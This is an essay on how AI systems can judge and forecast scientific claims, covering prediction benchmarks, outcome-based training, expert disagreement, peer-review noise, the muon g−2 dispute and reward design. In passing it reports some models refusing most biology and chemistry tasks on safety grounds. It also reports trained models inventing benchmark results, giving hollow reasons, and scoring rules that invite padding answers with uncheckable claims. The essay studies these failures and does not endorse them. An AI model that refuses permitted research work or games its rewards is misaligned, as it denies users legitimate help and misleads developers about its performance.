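The models in *SciPredict*, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the best available. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), the later GPT-5.4 answered between 77% and 90% of four-option questions correctly, depending on the field. Much of the difference from the *SciPredict* results may come from the questions. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from *SciPredict*'s multiple-choice questions, nearly every model did worse. A judge of new science seldom has a list of options that includes the right answer.

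*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tests the newest models on laboratory experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and hides each outcome until the model has committed to a prediction. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ended most of their runs by refusing on safety grounds. As a result, all thirteen model configurations have only 28 tasks in common, compared with 94 for the other eleven. Such refusals matter here because a judge that refuses to consider a claim in biology can't say whether the claim needs an experiment.

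A good score also needs a simple baseline for comparison. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 came first on Genentech's *Benchmark leaderboard* for predicting the results of biological screens, but a baseline built on gene frequency was "surprisingly competitive". Without such a baseline, a developer could mistake knowledge of a general pattern for insight into a particular experiment.

### Can they predict which AI method will work?

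Experiments in AI research are easier to collect because papers report results on shared benchmarks. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models two research ideas and asked which had done better. The test used 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the main model's training. To control for any preference for the first idea, the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. GPT-4.1 scored about 51%. With training on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and a tool for searching earlier papers, it scored 77%.

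Twenty-five experts also judged 45 of the pairs in language processing. A majority vote of five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the most accurate expert in each topic, with hindsight, gives 27. The system therefore did at least as well as good experts, but 45 pairs are too few to show a large lead. It scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, so leaked answers probably don't explain its success.

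Past results can also help without any training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 records of experiments on training and running language models. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each proposed change would help, with and without earlier records in its prompt. They scored the predictions by how closely the predicted ranking of the changes matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The average score across five research settings rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with them.

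More reasoning didn't make up for the missing information, as with judges that lacked a reference answer. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased the score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89. The weakest of 13 models with the records beat the strongest without them.

Records from a different setting helped less and can mislead. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights, would improve a small model, because similar changes had mostly worked elsewhere. But the small model already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude predicted the loss almost exactly without any records.

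### Citations and awards are outcomes too

Some outcomes become known without anyone running an experiment. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze the evidence available at a cutoff, usually January 2025, and asked models to predict what happened next. The test has more than 30,000 questions of four kinds: which papers would get the most citations, which award tier a paper would reach, what a professor would work on, and how models would score on benchmarks.

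Results varied greatly between these tasks. Models were close to the maximum accuracy at predicting benchmark scores, although they only had to pick one of five broad ranges. Letting them analyse the frozen data with software tools raised accuracy on citations by about 10 percentage points and barely changed it on awards. For papers after the cutoff, accuracy on award tiers ranged from 0% for Gemini 3 Flash to 33.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 25% for choosing among the four tiers at random. Ye and colleagues report no human baseline, so it isn't clear whether anyone could do much better. Ai2, a research institute, likewise found that even the best combinations of features left substantial error in predicting a paper's impact.

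A forecaster could predict citations perfectly and still be unable to tell whether a paper is correct. A paper can gather citations because other researchers are refuting it, and a correct paper in a small field may gather few. Ye and colleagues call their test "semi-verifiable" because anyone can check the citation count, but it is an imperfect proxy for the quality of the idea. Benchmark results are closer to what a judge has to decide, since they measure whether a method worked, although only on that benchmark.

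### Training a model on what happened

Developers can use outcomes as a reward as well as a test. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions about later events. The model states a probability p, the event happens (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0), and the reward is the negative Brier score:

reward = −(p − y)²

When the model gave no usable probability, one version of the training deducted 1, the same as for a completely confident mistake. Another deducted 0.25, the same as for a probability of 50%, so a missing answer was penalized no more than one expressing complete uncertainty.

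Reported gains are moderate. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a 5–10% improvement in Brier score from two early studies. In *FutureWorld* (2026), an agent searches for evidence on open questions and receives the same reward once the answers are known. Its predictions on a fixed set of 500 questions improved over eight consecutive days of training. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) extends this kind of training to biology, where the model estimates the probability that an experiment it hasn't seen will support a hypothesis.

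*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used a coarser reward to train a model to compare pairs of AI research ideas. The model gained 3 points for naming the better idea and lost 3 for naming the worse one, with up to 1 more point for the right format. This training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from about 25% to 71% on 869 test pairs. Ordinary training on the correct labels, without written reasoning, reached 77%, and the much larger GPT-5 scored 61% without training. As in Wen and colleagues' test, a pair counted only if the model chose the same idea in both orders.

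The gains shrank on 705 pairs from unfamiliar fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The trained versions of Qwen scored between 29% and 49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. A model that picked one idea in each pair at random and stuck to it would average 50%.

Better predictions also didn't guarantee better reasons. One version stopped giving reasons partway through training, since only the final answer and the format earned points. Another did best on both outside test sets, but its reasons had shrunk to remarks such as one idea being "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. A developer who wants a judge to explain its verdicts therefore needs to check the explanations separately.

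Rewards based on single outcomes are also noisy. If an experiment has a 70% chance of success, a model that correctly says 70% still loses 0.49 whenever the experiment fails. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a single outcome can produce reasoning that rationalises it. With enough repetition, models may drift towards predictions near 0% or 100%, which *Advancing Event Forecasting* treats as a sign that they have stopped searching and reasoning properly. One remedy is to stop training early.

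### What waiting costs, and what it misses

Writing the questions for *SciPredict* took $336,000 and 7,380 hours of expert time, or about $830 and 18 hours per experiment, even though others had already run and paid for the experiments. In Wang and colleagues' most compute-intensive setting, each record took about 400 hours on a high-end AI chip. Reinforcement learning needs thousands of outcomes, and a laboratory experiment can take months, so the developer may have replaced the model that made a prediction before the reward arrives.

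Many claims will never be tested. Nobody can rerun an ancient epidemic to find out what ended it, and few funders will pay to check a minor claim in an obscure paper. The claims that are tested aren't a random sample, because researchers spend their money where they expect a result. A judge's accuracy on tested claims may therefore not carry over to untested ones.

The recorded outcome can also be wrong. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published repeats of 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the originals and 36% of the repeats. Some repeats may have missed real effects, but a judge that had correctly doubted the originals would have scored poorly for years.

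Selective publication adds a bias that more data doesn't remove. Imagine 100 tested hypotheses, of which 30 succeed. If researchers publish all 30 successes but only 10 of the 70 failures, 75% of the published outcomes are positive. A model trained on them would learn to expect success 75% of the time and would look calibrated on further published results. To avoid this, a developer needs experiments whose results will become public whether they succeed or fail, for instance because the researchers registered them in advance.

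### The experimenter's regress

All of this assumes that people can recognise a competent experiment. The British sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that they often can't in a dispute. The usual sign of a competent experiment is that it gives the right result. When people disagree about what the right result is, they need a competent experiment to find it, but they need to know the result to tell which experiments are competent. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

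His main case was the search for gravitational waves, ripples in space-time that general relativity predicts. In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them. He had suspended heavy aluminium cylinders in Maryland and near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres apart, and recorded moments when cylinders at both sites vibrated at once. The signals were far stronger than theorists expected. Other groups built similar detectors, and by 1975 nearly all of them had found nothing.

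Collins interviewed the scientists and found that they disagreed about which detectors were good. The answer depended on whether strong waves existed, because a detector that registered nothing was a poor one if they did, and Weber's was a poor one if they didn't. Collins contrasted this with a kind of laser he had also studied, which nobody argued about because a working one could vaporise concrete.

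As a partial substitute, Weber's critics sent electrical pulses of known energy into the cylinders and measured how well each detector picked them up. But Collins pointed out that this test assumes a pulse affects a cylinder as a gravitational wave would, which a defender of Weber could deny. He concluded that evidence and logic alone had not ended the dispute, and that reputation and persuasion had helped.

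The philosopher and former physicist Allan Franklin rejected this account in a 1994 article, *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*. He argued that physicists had good reasons, independent of whether the waves existed, to reject Weber's claim. One critic found an error in Weber's computer program that produced false coincidences. Weber also reported coincidences with another group's detector, but a time-zone mix-up meant he was comparing recordings made about four hours apart. Critics who applied Weber's preferred method of analysis to their own data still found nothing.

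Collins replied that physicists still had to decide how much each of these faults mattered, and that their decisions looked inevitable only afterwards. Sylvia Culp, another philosopher, argued in 1995 that techniques resting on different assumptions can break the circle when they give the same result. Franklin has the stronger argument about Weber, since a four-hour error discredits a coincidence whatever anyone believes about gravitational waves. But Collins is right that such faults don't always turn up, and without them the dispute could have lasted much longer.

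### What this means for a judge told to defer to experiment

An instruction to defer to experiment doesn't tell a judge which experiments to believe. Consider a judge that gives last week's superconductor claim a 10% chance. A second laboratory then reports that the compound does superconduct. Assume that a competent laboratory always gets the right answer and an incompetent one is right half the time. How far the judge should move depends on how likely it thought the laboratory was to be competent before the report:

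| Chance that the laboratory is competent | Chance the claim is true, before | Chance the claim is true, after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 14% |

The unexpected result also lowers the judge's estimate of the chance that the laboratory is competent, from 80% to 44% in the first row. This is reasonable, because bad experiments produce surprising results more often than good ones do. The regress begins if the judge has no independent evidence of competence and uses the lower estimate to discount the same result again. The judge will then dismiss any experiment that contradicts its training, however many laboratories repeat it, while still appearing to defer to experiment.

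A developer can guard against this by having the judge assess the experiment before it sees the result. The judge receives the design, calibration data and planned analysis, and commits to how much weight it will give a positive or negative result. This removes the circularity but not the judge's other weaknesses. In Ho and colleagues' test, models saw only the plans and still approved three quarters of the unsound ones.

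Planted signals are a stronger safeguard because they test whether an experiment can find a real effect. In September 2010, a few members of LIGO, a later and far more sensitive gravitational-wave observatory, secretly added a fake signal to its data. The others found it, analysed it and drafted a paper before learning in March 2011 that it wasn't real. When LIGO recorded a genuine wave in 2015, physicists already had evidence that the team could find one. They also trusted the result because the signal had the shape that general relativity predicted, so they were still judging the experiment partly by its result.

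The equivalent test for the superconductor is to send each laboratory unlabelled samples of the new compound, a known superconductor and an ordinary metal. If a laboratory misclassifies the known samples, the judge no longer has reason to defer to it, whatever it reports about the compound. If two laboratories classify every known sample correctly and still disagree about the compound, the judge should report the disagreement instead of choosing the result it expected.

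## Which experts should a judge follow, and what if they disagree?

A judge that can't settle a claim by proof or experiment can still ask what experts think. If the experts disagree, the judge has to choose between them, usually without knowing enough to tell which one is right. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson, whom he calls a novice, can reasonably make this choice. The novice hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion on the subject that he considers worth trusting.

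*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper, describes two approaches a novice can take, which are to assess the issue directly or to assess how reliable the experts are. Goldman takes the second, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage on the issue itself. An AI judge isn't quite a novice in his sense, because it has absorbed opinions on almost every subject in training. Lee and colleagues found, by swapping reference answers, that a judge may grade by those opinions even when told not to.

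### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

1. **The experts' arguments**, including how well each expert answers the other's objections.
2. **Agreement from other experts** with one side or the other.
3. **Appraisals by other experts**, including degrees and other credentials.
4. **Interests and biases** that might distort an expert's opinion.
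5. **Track records** on earlier questions.

An AI judge with a search tool can collect all five faster than a person can, but some are more useful to it than others.

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises. However, Goldman argues that if one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, this is some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, because a well-coached witness can produce them too. They are an even poorer guide if a language model wrote the arguments, since it can argue fluently for either side. A judge would do better to list the objections each side has left unanswered than to ask which side is more convincing.

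Credentials are easy to look up. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because a university grants degrees to people who have mastered the methods its staff consider fundamental. A degree therefore helps a judge tell a physicist from an impostor, but not choose between two physicists who disagree about those methods.

Funding statements are also easy to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If 95% of company-sponsored reports are favourable, another favourable one should change a judge's opinion very little, whereas an unfavourable one would be more informative. Comparing two experts won't help if their whole field has the same interest, for example in exaggerating its results to attract funding.

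Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence. Today, only someone with the right training can say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. A person whose predictions repeatedly come true must know something that others don't. Goldman notes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to research a witness's past predictions, but an AI judge often could if the expert had made clear, dated ones. But a track record covers only settled questions, and an expert who was reliable on those may be less reliable on a question that still divides the field.

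### When a second expert adds nothing

The second kind of evidence, agreement, is the easiest to misuse. Suppose a judge thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true. Expert X accepts 80% of true claims of this sort and 20% of false ones, so X's acceptance multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the probability to 80%. If expert Y then accepts the claim too, Goldman's analysis says to multiply the odds again by

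P(Y accepts it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y accepts it, given that X does and it is false)

The result depends on how Y came to agree:

| Second expert | Agrees with X if the claim is true | Agrees with X if it is false | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually repeats what X says | 90% | 90% | 1 | 80% |
| Looks for faults in X's reasons | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
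| Runs a separate experiment | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

In the first row, Y is what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector. Y doesn't always agree with X, but is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right, so Y's agreement adds no evidence, and neither would that of a hundred such followers. Two experts who ran separate experiments would outweigh X and all the followers, because their combined factor is 16 and the group's is 4.

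The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he rejects the general principle that dependent opinions are worthless. He argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. One reason to doubt the principle is that followers may choose carefully whom to follow. If fifty chemists with no time to check a result all defer to the same colleague, their choice is evidence that the colleague is usually right. That evidence adds much less if the judge already knows the colleague's record.

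Search results don't show an AI judge which sources depend on one another. Twenty articles may repeat one press release, and five reviews may rely on the same experiment. A judge should therefore count independent sets of data rather than documents. Asking several language models doesn't avoid the problem, because they can make the same mistakes.

### How consistent are expert reviewers?

Even independent experts often disagree about the same piece of work. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same sample of submissions. Lawrence (2024), in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, gives the decisions on the 166 papers that both committees reviewed:

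| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They still agreed more often than chance would predict, since random decisions at the same acceptance rates would have produced about 64 disagreements. Cohen's κ, the measure used in the finance test, is 0.33.

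The conference, by then about five times larger, repeated the experiment in 2021. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers and that about half of the accepted papers would again have been different if the review had been rerun. The organisers also surveyed authors and found that even co-authors of the same paper disagreed about quality. NeurIPS's *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions* suggests that assessing quality may have "no objectively right answer".

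These experiments measured publication decisions, which depend on interest and clarity as well as correctness, so they don't show that reviewers disagree half the time about whether a result is true. But a developer who trains a judge on one committee's decisions is treating noisy labels as ground truth, and the noise is greatest for borderline papers.

Some of the variation in experts' judgments is systematic. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a leading research university, where 142 researchers each reviewed 15 randomly assigned medical proposals out of 150. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

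The second result is persuasive because the same proposal went to randomly assigned reviewers, some close to its subject and some far from it. Specialists may see faults that others miss, or may be stricter about their own subject. Either way, a developer shouldn't treat a close specialist's score for one proposal as equivalent to a distant specialist's score for another. Novel proposals' lower scores are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how well all 150 projects would have turned out, and highly novel ones may fail more often. Boudreau and colleagues think the pattern reflects limits in how people evaluate new ideas.

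### Experts do better when someone challenges them

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about judging whether claims are true, rather than whether papers are good. In the study, specialists with PhD-level training checked claims in research reports written by AI systems. Each specialist proposed research questions in a field where they had published, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. They labelled each claim as supported by the scientific literature, contradicted by it, or inconclusive.

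The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the others. They made most of the false ones by introducing realistic errors into sentences from the reports, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The true ones were narrow claims they had checked against a cited source. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

This figure probably understates how good the specialists were at ordinary checking. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 (84%) had been altered and were unsupported, compared with only 27% of the ordinary claims. A specialist who tended to trust plausible sentences would therefore do much worse on the hidden claims than on the rest of the report. Even so, the result shows that specialists working alone can miss many planted errors in their own fields.

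Huang and colleagues then used a procedure they call audit-then-score:

1. An AI agent checks the same claims and gives a verdict with its evidence.
2. If it disagrees with the current label, an expert compares the agent's reasons with the reasons on record.
3. If the agent's case is stronger, the expert changes the label.
4. The researchers score the agent against the revised labels.

They repeated this with three increasingly capable agents. The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3% and finally 90.9%. The next table breaks down the first of these rounds, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

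| Expert at first | Agent | Expert right after the audit | Expert wrong after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |

The experts changed their minds in 32 of the 40 cases where the agent correctly contradicted them. They also kept the correct label in 19 of the 23 cases where it wrongly contradicted them, so they weren't simply deferring to it. But they corrected none of the 16 errors they shared with the agent. The procedure depends on disagreement to find mistakes, so the agent needs to make different mistakes from the expert.

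The audits also took less expert time than the original labelling. The whole project took experts over 400 hours, and the first labels accounted for about two thirds of the effort on the test set. Experts had to consider 621 claims at the start, then 361, 247 and 182 in the three audits. When the researchers simulated auditing only a quarter of the disagreements in each round, final accuracy was 76.2%, so skipping audits saved time but considerably reduced accuracy.

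The lesson for developers is to store an expert's reasons along with the label and to let later evidence overturn both. This works best when the literature contains an answer that the expert overlooked. Huang and colleagues say that their agents act as literature reviewers and can't run new experiments where the literature "is silent or conflicted". When a finding is contested, two experts can read the same papers, understand each other's reasons and still disagree.

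### Judges trained on the community's verdict

A developer can train a judge to predict how the whole research community will respond, instead of choosing particular experts to follow. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations to measure that response. They built 720,341 pairs from a set of 2.1 million papers. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, and one had significantly more citations than the other. A model read the two titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked one. It got a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

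The training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of the much larger GPT-5.4. A prediction counted only if the model picked the same paper when the two were shown in reverse order. The trained model was just as accurate on papers published after its training data ended (83.1%), and it also predicted which paper had higher peer-review scores (88.5%) or received more attention online (86.3%). The improvement remained when the researchers matched papers by author and institution or by topic, so the model had learned more than which laboratories and subjects are popular.

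Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, wanted a judge that considers whether an idea suits a given research goal. They used a model to extract a goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer-science papers, leaving out the results. They sorted the papers into five groups by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained for this task, picked the right group for 48.0% of unfamiliar papers, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without this training and about 20% for guessing. The trained model was within one group of the right answer 90.6% of the time.

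Each goal in their data comes from one paper, so no goal has both a successful and an unsuccessful idea. The model could therefore get part of its accuracy by recognising popular goals, a weakness similar to the one Kale and colleagues see in Tong and colleagues' work.

Both groups then used their judge as a reward to train a second model to propose ideas. Other AI models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original's, but they disagreed greatly about how good the ideas were. In the test by Kale and colleagues, GPT-4.1 rated 81.8% of the trained model's ideas as impactful, while GPT-5.1 rated only 19.9% as impactful. All three evaluators favoured the trained model, so the evidence that training improved the ideas is stronger than the evidence for how much. Nobody carried out the ideas in either study.

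Like the citation forecasts in *Proof of Time*, this training doesn't require the judge to consider whether a paper is right. In an example from Tong and colleagues, the judge compares two papers on training language models and correctly predicts that the one about an optimisation algorithm will get more citations. Its reasons are how general the topic is, how recently the papers appeared and how long such algorithms stay in use. These are sensible reasons for predicting attention, but most of them would hold even if the algorithm didn't work as described.

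Claims that get more attention are sometimes less likely to be true. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined papers that three large projects in psychology, economics and social science had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations on average, and the gap didn't close after the failures became public. Surprising claims probably attract attention and are also more likely to be false. In a sample like this, a judge that chose papers by predicting their citations would tend to prefer the ones that failed to replicate, even if its predictions were perfect.

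A related danger is that a model may invent results. The model that Kale and colleagues trained proposed a system to help face recognition detect photos and masks. The proposal includes the claim that the system achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", but nobody had built or tested it. Kale and colleagues present the proposal as an example of an idea judged impactful and praise its technical detail. A single example doesn't show how often this happens, but a reward for expected citations doesn't directly discourage invented results. Such a reward may also encourage models to propose whatever is already popular.

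A developer can reasonably use a judge trained on citations to decide which new papers people should read first, but not to decide whether a paper's claims are accurate.

### The muon: one question, two predictions

A dispute about the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, shows how much the choice of grading rule can matter. A muon behaves like a tiny magnet. Simple theory gives its magnetic strength, g, as exactly 2, and quantum effects make it about 0.1% larger. Physicists measure and predict the excess, (g − 2)/2, very precisely. A mismatch between measurement and prediction could mean that particles missing from the Standard Model affect the muon.

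The hardest part of the prediction is the effect of quarks and the strong force that binds them. Physicists can estimate it from measured collisions between electrons and positrons, or calculate it from the theory by dividing space and time into a grid called a lattice. In 2020, the Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, an international group formed to agree on a prediction, relied on the collision data because the lattice calculations weren't yet precise enough.

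On 7 April 2021, physicists at Fermilab announced a measurement well above that prediction. The same day, the Budapest–Marseille–Wuppertal collaboration published a much more precise lattice calculation, which nearly closed the gap. In 2025, the Theory Initiative switched to an average of lattice calculations, and Fermilab released its final measurement. The values below are in units of 10⁻¹¹, and the measurements are averages that include an earlier experiment.

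| | Prediction | Measurement | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, collision data | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 116,592,061 ± 41 | 251 ± 59 | 4.2 |
| 2021, new lattice calculation | 116,591,954 ± 57 | 116,592,061 ± 41 | 107 ± 70 | 1.5 |
| 2025, average of lattice calculations | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 116,592,072 ± 15 | 39 ± 64 | 0.6 |

A gap of 4.2 standard errors would occur by chance about once in 40,000 tries, but only if both error estimates are right. Few physicists doubted the experiment, unlike in the dispute over Weber's gravitational waves. The main question was whether the prediction was wrong.

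In 2023, the CMD-3 experiment in Novosibirsk obtained collision data that supported a higher prediction and contradicted earlier experiments. Nobody could explain the conflict, so the Theory Initiative left the collision data out of the new average in its 2025 revision. The revised prediction is less precise than the measurement, so a small effect from unknown particles could still go undetected.

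### Four ways to grade a contested finding

Suppose a developer asks three models in April 2021 whether the Standard Model correctly predicts the muon's magnetism. The first answers, "No, the measurement is 4.2 standard errors above the prediction." The second answers, "Yes, the prediction from collision data is too low, and the lattice calculation is closer to the truth." The third says the question is unsettled and gives both predictions with the evidence for each. The second answer later looked right.

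| Grading rule | "No" in 2021 | "Yes" in 2021 | "Unsettled" in 2021 | "Yes" after the 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the majority view | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Match a named authority | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Report the range of positions with their evidence | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| State a probability | No score yet | No score yet | No score yet | Good score |

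In 2021, several groups had published precise predictions based on collision data, and only one lattice calculation was comparably precise. A judge that followed the majority of predictions would have favoured "No". But the groups had combined largely the same collision experiments, so, by Goldman's point about second experts, their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. A judge that counted independent methods instead would have found one on each side, which would have changed the grade.

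**Matching a named authority** is easy and gives consistent grades, since the Theory Initiative publishes a recommended value. But under this rule, "Yes" is wrong in 2021 and right in 2025, although the answer hasn't changed. Developers who use the rule should record the date of the authority's statement with the criterion. Otherwise, a judge may still be using a reference answer from 2020 to fail correct answers years after the authority has withdrawn it.

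**A judge can require an answer to report the range of positions with their evidence.** Under this rule, the balanced answer passes in 2021, and an updated version would pass in 2025. The judge can check this without knowing who is right, as with the two values for the expansion of the universe. But the rule penalises the answer that later looked right, because it commits to one side without describing the other. A developer can reduce the penalty by letting an answer take a side as long as it reports the opposing evidence fairly.

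The difficulty is deciding which positions belong in the range. Goldman says he wouldn't advise a novice to trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists, because he assumes creationists depend more on a few leaders. By the same reasoning, views shouldn't all get equal space. A specialist should list the positions and the main evidence for each, and the rubric should deduct points from answers that present a settled question as open. Otherwise, a model could earn full marks by adding "experts disagree" to every answer.

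A judge can **state a probability** for an event that will settle the question, such as "The Theory Initiative's next recommended prediction will be within two standard errors of the measured value." Suppose the first model gives this a 20% chance, the second 90% and the third 50%. After the 2025 revision, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.64, 0.01 and 0.25. This is the only one of the four rules that rewards the second model for having been right early, though it does so four years later.

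A developer who can't wait might score each probability by its distance from the average expert forecast. If the experts had said 30% on average, the first model's squared distance would be 0.01 and the second's 0.36. The second model would again do worst, because this rule also rewards matching the majority. Waiting has a problem too, because the event is a decision by the Theory Initiative, so the score measures how well a model predicted an expert group's opinion. The group had good reasons to change its mind, but its decision still isn't the ground truth.

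For training, the most practical choice is probably to reward a fair account of the positions now and record a probability to score later. If the answer must give a single verdict, the developer should at least know that two of the four rules would have taught a model in 2021 that "Yes" was simply wrong.

### Balanced answers, one-sided judges

The third rule needs a judge that can recognise when a question is open. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) found that models which give balanced answers often take sides when acting as judges. They collected questions on which people disagree, each with two possible positions. Most concern morals, taste or politics, but 84 are unsolved questions such as whether parallel universes exist.

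They gave five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, three tasks:

- **Answering.** The model agreed, disagreed or said that the question was debatable.
- **Judging.** The model read a short argument for each position, written by another copy of itself. It either picked the better one, with a tie allowed, or scored each separately from 0 to 10.
- **Debate.** Two copies argued for three rounds, and a third picked a winner or declared a tie.

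The models were generally most neutral when answering questions. Every model became less neutral when comparing two arguments directly, and on unsolved questions the models were also less neutral when scoring the arguments separately. Debate didn't restore their neutrality. The share of debates that ended in a tie depended mainly on which model was judging and hardly at all on which models were debating.

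In scientific disputes with mixed results, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections, the judges tended to favour "no". In 2023, a review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical trials, concluded that cranberry products reduce the risk for some groups, including women with repeated infections. A judge that defaulted to "no" would have marked down an answer that gave this conclusion.

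The experiment probably exaggerates how partisan the judges were. A judge can think one argument is better written without believing its conclusion, and the judges were prompted to look for helpfulness, relevance and detail as well as accuracy. Radharapu and colleagues themselves observed that judges put reasoning and presentation ahead of the position taken. When a judge scored each response separately, it counted as neutral only if the two scores were identical, so a 7 and an 8 counted as taking a side.

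When answering questions, the models were also neutral partly because of their instructions. In an early trial, GPT-4o usually picked a side unless the prompt offered a neutral option. A developer should therefore state in the criterion that a claim may be unsettled, rather than expect a judge to raise the possibility unprompted.

In a newer test of factual judgment, Huang and colleagues let experts mark a claim as inconclusive, but for their main results they combined these claims with the contradicted ones when scoring AI fact-checkers. A fact-checker that calls an open question false therefore gets the same score as one that recognises it as open.

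Radharapu and colleagues also didn't test whether judges prefer a balanced answer to a one-sided one, which is what a developer using the third rule most needs to know. The developer can check this by pairing the same balanced answer with an argument for one position and with an equally well-written argument for the other. If the judge prefers the balanced answer in only one pair, it is probably grading by its own opinion of the dispute.

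## Does rewarding only checkable claims make models conventional?

A developer who doesn't trust a judge's opinion on open questions can have the judge abstain on them and reward only claims it can check. This removes many false positives. The worry is that new claims are then rarely rewarded, so a model trained this way will learn to avoid them and repeat what textbooks say.

### What a new claim earns

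Suppose someone asks a model how to make solar cells more efficient. It can repeat a textbook claim or propose a new salt. The textbook claim has a 98% chance of being true, and there is a 95% chance that the judge can assess it. For the new claim, the figures are 40% and 10%. Assume that the judge is always right about the claims it assesses, and that true and false claims are equally easy to assess. The reward is +1 for a confirmed claim, −1 for a refuted one and 0 for one the judge can't assess. The expected rewards are:

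- textbook claim: 0.95 × (0.98 − 0.02) = 0.912
- new claim: 0.10 × (0.40 − 0.60) = −0.02
- no claim at all: 0

Even silence has a higher expected reward than the new claim. This is partly reasonable, because the new claim is more likely to be false than true. But a real discovery may be worth much more than another correct textbook statement. If a confirmed new claim earns 20, its expected reward is 0.10 × (0.40 × 20 − 0.60) = 0.74, which is higher than for silence but still lower than for the textbook statement. A confirmed new claim would have to earn more than 24 for its expected reward to exceed the textbook statement's.

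The treatment of abstentions matters as much as the value of a discovery:

| Reward for an unassessed claim | Textbook claim | New claim, worth 1 if true | New claim, worth 20 if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.862 | −0.92 | −0.16 |
| 0 | 0.912 | −0.02 | 0.74 |
| +1 | 0.962 | 0.88 | 1.64 |
| Left out of the average | 0.96 | −0.20 | 7.4 |

In the last row, the valuable new claim wins easily, and it would still win at any value above 3.9. The bias towards textbook claims therefore comes from two scoring decisions, which a developer can change while still rewarding only checkable claims.

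Leaving unassessed claims out of the average creates a different problem, because a model can then add inventions without lowering its score. An answer with one confirmed textbook claim and nine inventions that nobody can assess averages 0.1 if the unassessed claims count as 0, but 1.0 if they are left out.

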